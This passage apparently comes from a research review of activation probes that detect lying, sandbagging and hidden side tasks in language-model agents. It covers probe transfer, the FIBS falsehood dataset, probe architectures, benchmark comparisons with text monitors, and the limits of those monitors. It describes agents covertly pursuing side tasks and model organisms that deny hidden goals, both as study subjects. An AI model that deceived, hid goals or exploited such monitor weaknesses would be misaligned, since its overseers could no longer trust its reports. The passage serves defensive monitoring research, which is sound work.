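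Probes face a harder test when the situation changes. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, probes on Llama's activations identified a prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for predicting the model's later behaviour reached only 0.801. Probes trained on one domain failed to transfer to another in five of six cases.

The source of the training text also matters. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) compared four kinds of training examples: natural behaviour, behaviour the model had an incentive to show, behaviour a prompt asked for, and off-policy text. Probes for behaviours evident in the text were robust. Probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging, which depend more on the model's intentions, were much more sensitive to a change of domain, and deception lost the most AUROC of the eight behaviours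 tested. The team recommends testing probes on replies the model had an incentive to give, because such tests can predict failures in real monitoring.

### Selecting directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe trained only on role-play could transfer better if it used fewer directions. They started with principal component analysis, which finds the direction u₁ along which the role-play activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction u₂ along which they vary most after that, and so on. They kept the first 100 of these components. A probe restricted to a subset S of them computes

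score = Σ w_i (u_i·h) + b, summed over the components i in S

where h is the activation after rescaling each of its entries to a common mean and spread. Leaving a component out prevents the probe from using whatever varies along it. In the earlier example in which being told to lie moved the activation √3 times as far as lying did, removing the instruction's direction would raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 on replies that all followed the same instruction.

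To find out whether a good subset exists, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search. They started with no components and tried adding each of the 100 in turn. For each candidate, they fitted the weights on role-play and measured the AUROC on labelled examples from the target setting. They kept the component that helped most and repeated this until no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001. They then tested the selected subset on target examples that the search hadn't used.

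The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The AUROC rose from 0.706 with all directions to 0.929 for insider-trading reports, and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging. These scores are close to those of probes trained on the target settings (0.936 and 0.869), although the greedy probe's weights still came only from role-play. The original probe had combined the useful components with others that didn't transfer.

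The greedy search is more a diagnosis than a method, because it needs labelled target examples, and an operator who had those could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore looked for ways to identify the useful components without those labels. Choosing the components with the most variance matched the greedy search only on the insider-trading follow-up question, which the original probe already handled well. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than using every direction.

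Even ranking components by the size of their weights in a probe trained on the target data was unreliable, and on sandbagging it gave an AUROC below 0.5. This is probably because a component can separate the classes in both settings but in opposite directions. If deceptive replies score high on a component in role-play and low in sandbagging, the component would look useful in both settings, but weights learned from role-play would have the wrong sign for sandbagging. The greedy search avoids such components because it tests the role-play weights on the target.

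Descriptions of the components worked better. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how likely it was to apply elsewhere. The highest score was 6, and Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6 in both runs.

A probe on these 19 components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy one. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The 19-component probe beat a probe on the other 81 components in every setting, so the descriptions contain useful information about transfer. However, Yoo and Skapars used one 8-billion-parameter model, one layer and one training set, and they didn't alter the components to check that the descriptions were accurate.

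### Training on 28 kinds of falsehood

Selecting directions can't make up for kinds of deception missing from the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead assembled what they believe is the largest and most diverse set of falsehoods for training probes. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a falsehood. The conversations fall into 28 families that differ in topic or format.

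They labelled these conversations without establishing what each model believes. A contextual falsehood contradicts a fact stated earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a tool call, so it can be labelled from the transcript alone. Labelling an introspective falsehood, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, requires knowledge of that particular model. FIBS consists of contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts. Its labels therefore apply to any competent model, so the team could use the same conversations to train probes on nine models. A check by a stronger language model suggested that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

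Most of the conversations (76%) start from an existing dataset and add a question about the last answer. The assistant's reply to that question determines the label.

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, a probe that detects only the word "Yes", or only whether the first answer was true, has an AUROC of 0.5. To do better, the probe needs information about how the reply fits the earlier answer, which the model can compute only from context. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly removed a different ambiguity by using true answers that disobeyed an instruction.

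Another 18% of the conversations come from families in which various models lied in deception games, under pressure, or while playing disreputable characters. The team added off-policy examples to these families so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising who wrote the text. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as very long conversations and misreported tool results.

Only 5.5% of the dataset's conversations include written reasoning, and most of the conversations are simple and artificial. For seven of the nine models, all the text was off-policy. Contextual falsehoods are evident in the transcript, and the probes that were robust to off-policy training were for behaviours of that kind, which may explain the apparent conflict with the findings on such training.

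### Four probe designs

All four probe designs in the study use activations from the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The table gives each design's number of trained parameters for Qwen3.5-397B and its AUROC on held-out FIBS conversations. The two designs that read one token use a separate probe for each layer, and their AUROC is the average over those probes.

| Probe | Tokens | Parameters | AUROC on held-out FIBS |
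|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| Small neural network ensemble | One | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| Covariance (EFC) | Final exchange | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Final exchange | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The two ensembles score the last token before the end of the turn at each layer and average the results. The covariance probe reduces each token's activations to a short vector g_t and computes both the mean of these vectors and their covariance,

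C = (1/n) Σ (g_t − ḡ)(g_t − ḡ)ᵀ

where ḡ is the mean over the n tokens. The covariance shows which features rise and fall together across the text, which the mean cannot. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same mean as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the two features have a covariance of +1 in the first pair and −1 in the second. This probe ignores the order of the tokens.

The axial probe is a small transformer. In each of its four blocks, attention first carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and then combines the layers at each token. The probe can therefore use both token order and differences between layers.

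The covariance probe has about half as many parameters as the small neural networks but beats them on held-out FIBS. Reading more tokens and combining the layers before scoring evidently helps more on this data than adding parameters to a probe that reads one token.

### Agents with a side task

The main test applied these probes, without further training, to agents that might be doing something the user hadn't asked for. It used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 628 tasks from BashArena. In some runs the agent had only the user's task, and in others its system prompt also gave it a side task. A language model judged each step to find the first one that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, while earlier steps and every step of the runs without a side task counted as negative. After each step, the team asked a fixed question and took the contrast score.

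On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's visible messages and actions as text. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference is larger at a strict threshold. The table compares the recall of the covariance probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same BashArena steps, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku 5.5 | Recall, probe | Recall, Haiku 5.5 |
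|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

Haiku was not always the best text monitor. Kimi K3 was better than Haiku at detecting Qwen's side tasks, but still flagged 25 to 28 percentage points fewer positive steps than the covariance probe on the two benchmarks. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of the positive steps and the covariance probe flagged 64.5%.

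The comparison may also understate what strong text monitors can do. Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on about half of the positive steps from Qwen and about 5% of the negative ones. The team counted each block as the highest possible suspicion, so no threshold gave a false-positive rate of 1%. The text monitors also couldn't read the agents' private reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded because they expect future models' written reasoning to become less informative.

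The probes have an advantage that could make the test too easy, because the agent's system prompt describes the side task and attention can carry that information into every later token. Suppose a probe detected only whether a side task was in the prompt. It would rank every positive step above every honest step but would do no better than chance against the earlier steps of the same runs. Of the 16,896 negative steps from Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, 11,021 come from honest runs and 5,875 are earlier steps, so its AUROC would be

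(11,021 + ½ × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83.

On BashArena, the same calculation gives 0.73. The actual scores are far higher, so besides the instruction, the probes must also detect something that changes once the agent starts on the side task. That might just be how far the run has progressed, since positive steps come later.

### Data, probe size and model size

Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the training data from 3,000 conversations to the full set of 152,980, and AUROC on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. Going from 39,000 conversations to the full set improved all four probe designs on each of the three largest models, and nine of the twelve gains were clearly above zero. Most gains were small. On Qwen3.5-397B they ranged from 0.003 to 0.010, although the small neural networks gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. Even a gain of 0.01 matters near the top of the scale, because going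 from 0.97 to 0.98 removes a third of the ranking errors.

The number of families had little effect once the number of conversations was fixed. The team trained 640 probes on different random selections of families. With 6,000 conversations, using several families often beat using one, by 0.016 to 0.049 AUROC for the two ensembles. With 39,000 conversations, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This result concerns only SHADE-Arena, where every test case ends in a question about the agent's conduct, much as most FIBS conversations end in a question about an answer. A single family may already contain most of the variety that this test requires. Variety might matter more for a probe without a follow-up question.

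The benefit of a larger probe depended on the model. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98 and the linear ensemble 0.89. Differences in recall were larger and sometimes favoured the simpler probe. At a false-positive rate of 1% on SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe caught 64.5% of Kimi K3's positive steps and the linear ensemble 16.4%, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear ensemble caught 45.6% and the covariance probe 29.1%. Larger probes can therefore score near-perfectly on FIBS without having an advantage on a new kind of text.

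Model size had the largest effect, at least among the smaller models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 14% of positive steps for Qwen3.5-2B, 75% for the 27B model and 73% for the 397B model, so the gain had levelled off by 27 billion parameters. Part of the gain may come from the test itself, because each model produced its own runs and Qwen3.5-2B started on the side task in only 66 of the 206 runs that included one. A small model may also represent its own conduct less clearly, or lose track of the user's request.

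On Cooney and colleagues' hidden-goal organisms, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Linear probes trained on FIBS that read one token at one layer help to estimate roughly how much of this 0.19 improvement came from the training data and how much from the probe design. Their medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. At the best of these layers, the axial design accounts for about 0.09 of the improvement, and the training data and all other differences between the studies account for at most about 0.11. At the worst layer, the design accounts for the whole improvement. The best layer was chosen on the test cases, so the estimate of the data's share is probably too high.

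### Falsehoods that the transcript cannot reveal

FIBS contains almost no introspective falsehoods, so the hidden-goal organisms also test whether a probe can transfer from contradictions in a text to a belief that appears only in the model. In the clearest comparison, two organisms denied having the same goal, though only one had it. The team removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. No monitor that relied only on the text could have done this, because both organisms gave the same answers.

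The team trained a new probe on each organism's own activations, so the result doesn't show that a probe trained on one model would work on another. Across the eight organisms, the median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear ensemble and 0.91 for the axial probe, so the larger probe gave almost no benefit here.

The probe scored an AUROC of 99.7% on the Bird Labs organism's denials to enterprise customers, but only about 75% on its denials to free customers. The scores differ because the team trained the organism to match a copy of the model whose prompt contained the hidden goal only for enterprise customers, so its denials to free customers are true by design.

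A third test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with the same letter all ten times it was asked. The team then added a hint pointing to another answer and collected cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe detected almost perfectly whether the final answer matched the model's original one, although nothing in the visible reply showed this. The probabilities these models assigned to "Yes" and "No" worked equally well, so the probe was useful mainly on some of the other models.

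### False alarms at a strict threshold

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. In the agent tests, they chose each threshold to give a false-positive rate of exactly 1% on the same steps they used to measure recall. An operator would have to set the threshold in advance, using other tasks.

The rate is also per step, so false alarms accumulate over a run. An honest Qwen3.5-397B run had about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If errors were independent, at least one false alarm would occur in 27% of the SHADE-Arena runs and 54% of the BashArena runs.

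Thresholds transferred better when the probe judged a single answer. The multiple-choice tests used a threshold that 5% of honest FIBS conversations exceed. On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53 to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. On the two smallest, Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, the axial and covariance probes flagged between 20 and 97% of the honest answers. With the same kind of threshold, the axial probe caught at least 86% of the false answers about politically sensitive topics from Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, with a false-positive rate of at most 4%.

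Zhang and colleagues got much lower recall on agents that did everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping. AgentDecept consists of 477 tasks that put pressure on the agent, for example through a message from an authority, a faulty tool or a limit on searches. A language model compares the agent's reports with the record of what the agent saw and did, and labels false claims, omissions and evasions. An honest report of a failure doesn't count as deception.

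The agents in AgentDecept were mostly closed models, so Zhang and colleagues had no access to their activations. They replayed the transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, trained linear probes on its activations and scored each transcript by its highest token score. The table shows the results for Gemini agents, with the false-positive rate measured per turn.

| Target | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
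|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.979 corresponds to 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so a few harmless turns must have unusually high scores. The perfect recall in the last column also needs correcting, because Zhang and colleagues counted recall by transcript but false alarms by turn. Benchmark transcripts averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a 5% false-positive rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of harmless transcripts of that length.

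A replayed transcript also can't reveal information that was only in the original model's activations. GLM's activations contain what GLM derives from the text, so its probes can detect a report that contradicts an earlier tool result, but not information that Gemini represented internally and left out of the transcript. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' terms, they can detect only contextual falsehoods. The test includes 37 transcripts with false claims, so each one changes recall by almost three percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

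### Training with few positive examples

FIBS makes up for the scarcity of real deception by generating tens of thousands of falsehoods. A developer who has caught a model misbehaving only a few times might prefer to train on those cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this approach on spam detection and on honesty in MASK. They trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or all they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

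On average across the five best kinds of probe, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

A difference-of-means probe shows why negatives can partly replace positives. If the noise in each activation has variance σ² in some direction, the noise in the difference between the two class averages has variance

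σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Unlimited negatives are therefore worth at most a doubling of the positives in a balanced set, because they can't make the average of the positives more precise. This calculation assumes that the positives are a fair sample of the misbehaviour. If all five come from one kind of deception, more negatives won't help the probe find another.

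Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write synthetic variations on the real spam examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Zhang and colleagues also used synthetic dialogues because they had few real examples of omission and evasion. Their combined detector was weaker than their detector for false claims.

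Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. In the spam experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the trend was uneven and was clearest with ten positives or fewer. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise saw improvement in larger agents.

The gains from extra negatives did not carry over well from email to text messages. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages, the extra negatives changed AUROC by about 0.01 in either direction and lowered recall by 3 to 6 percentage points. The additional emails made the boundary more precise for email but gave no information about how ordinary text messages score. Neither the spam experiment nor the honesty experiment shows that a few examples would be enough to catch a new kind of deception, because spam is an easy concept for a modern model and the honesty training and test replies both came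 from MASK.
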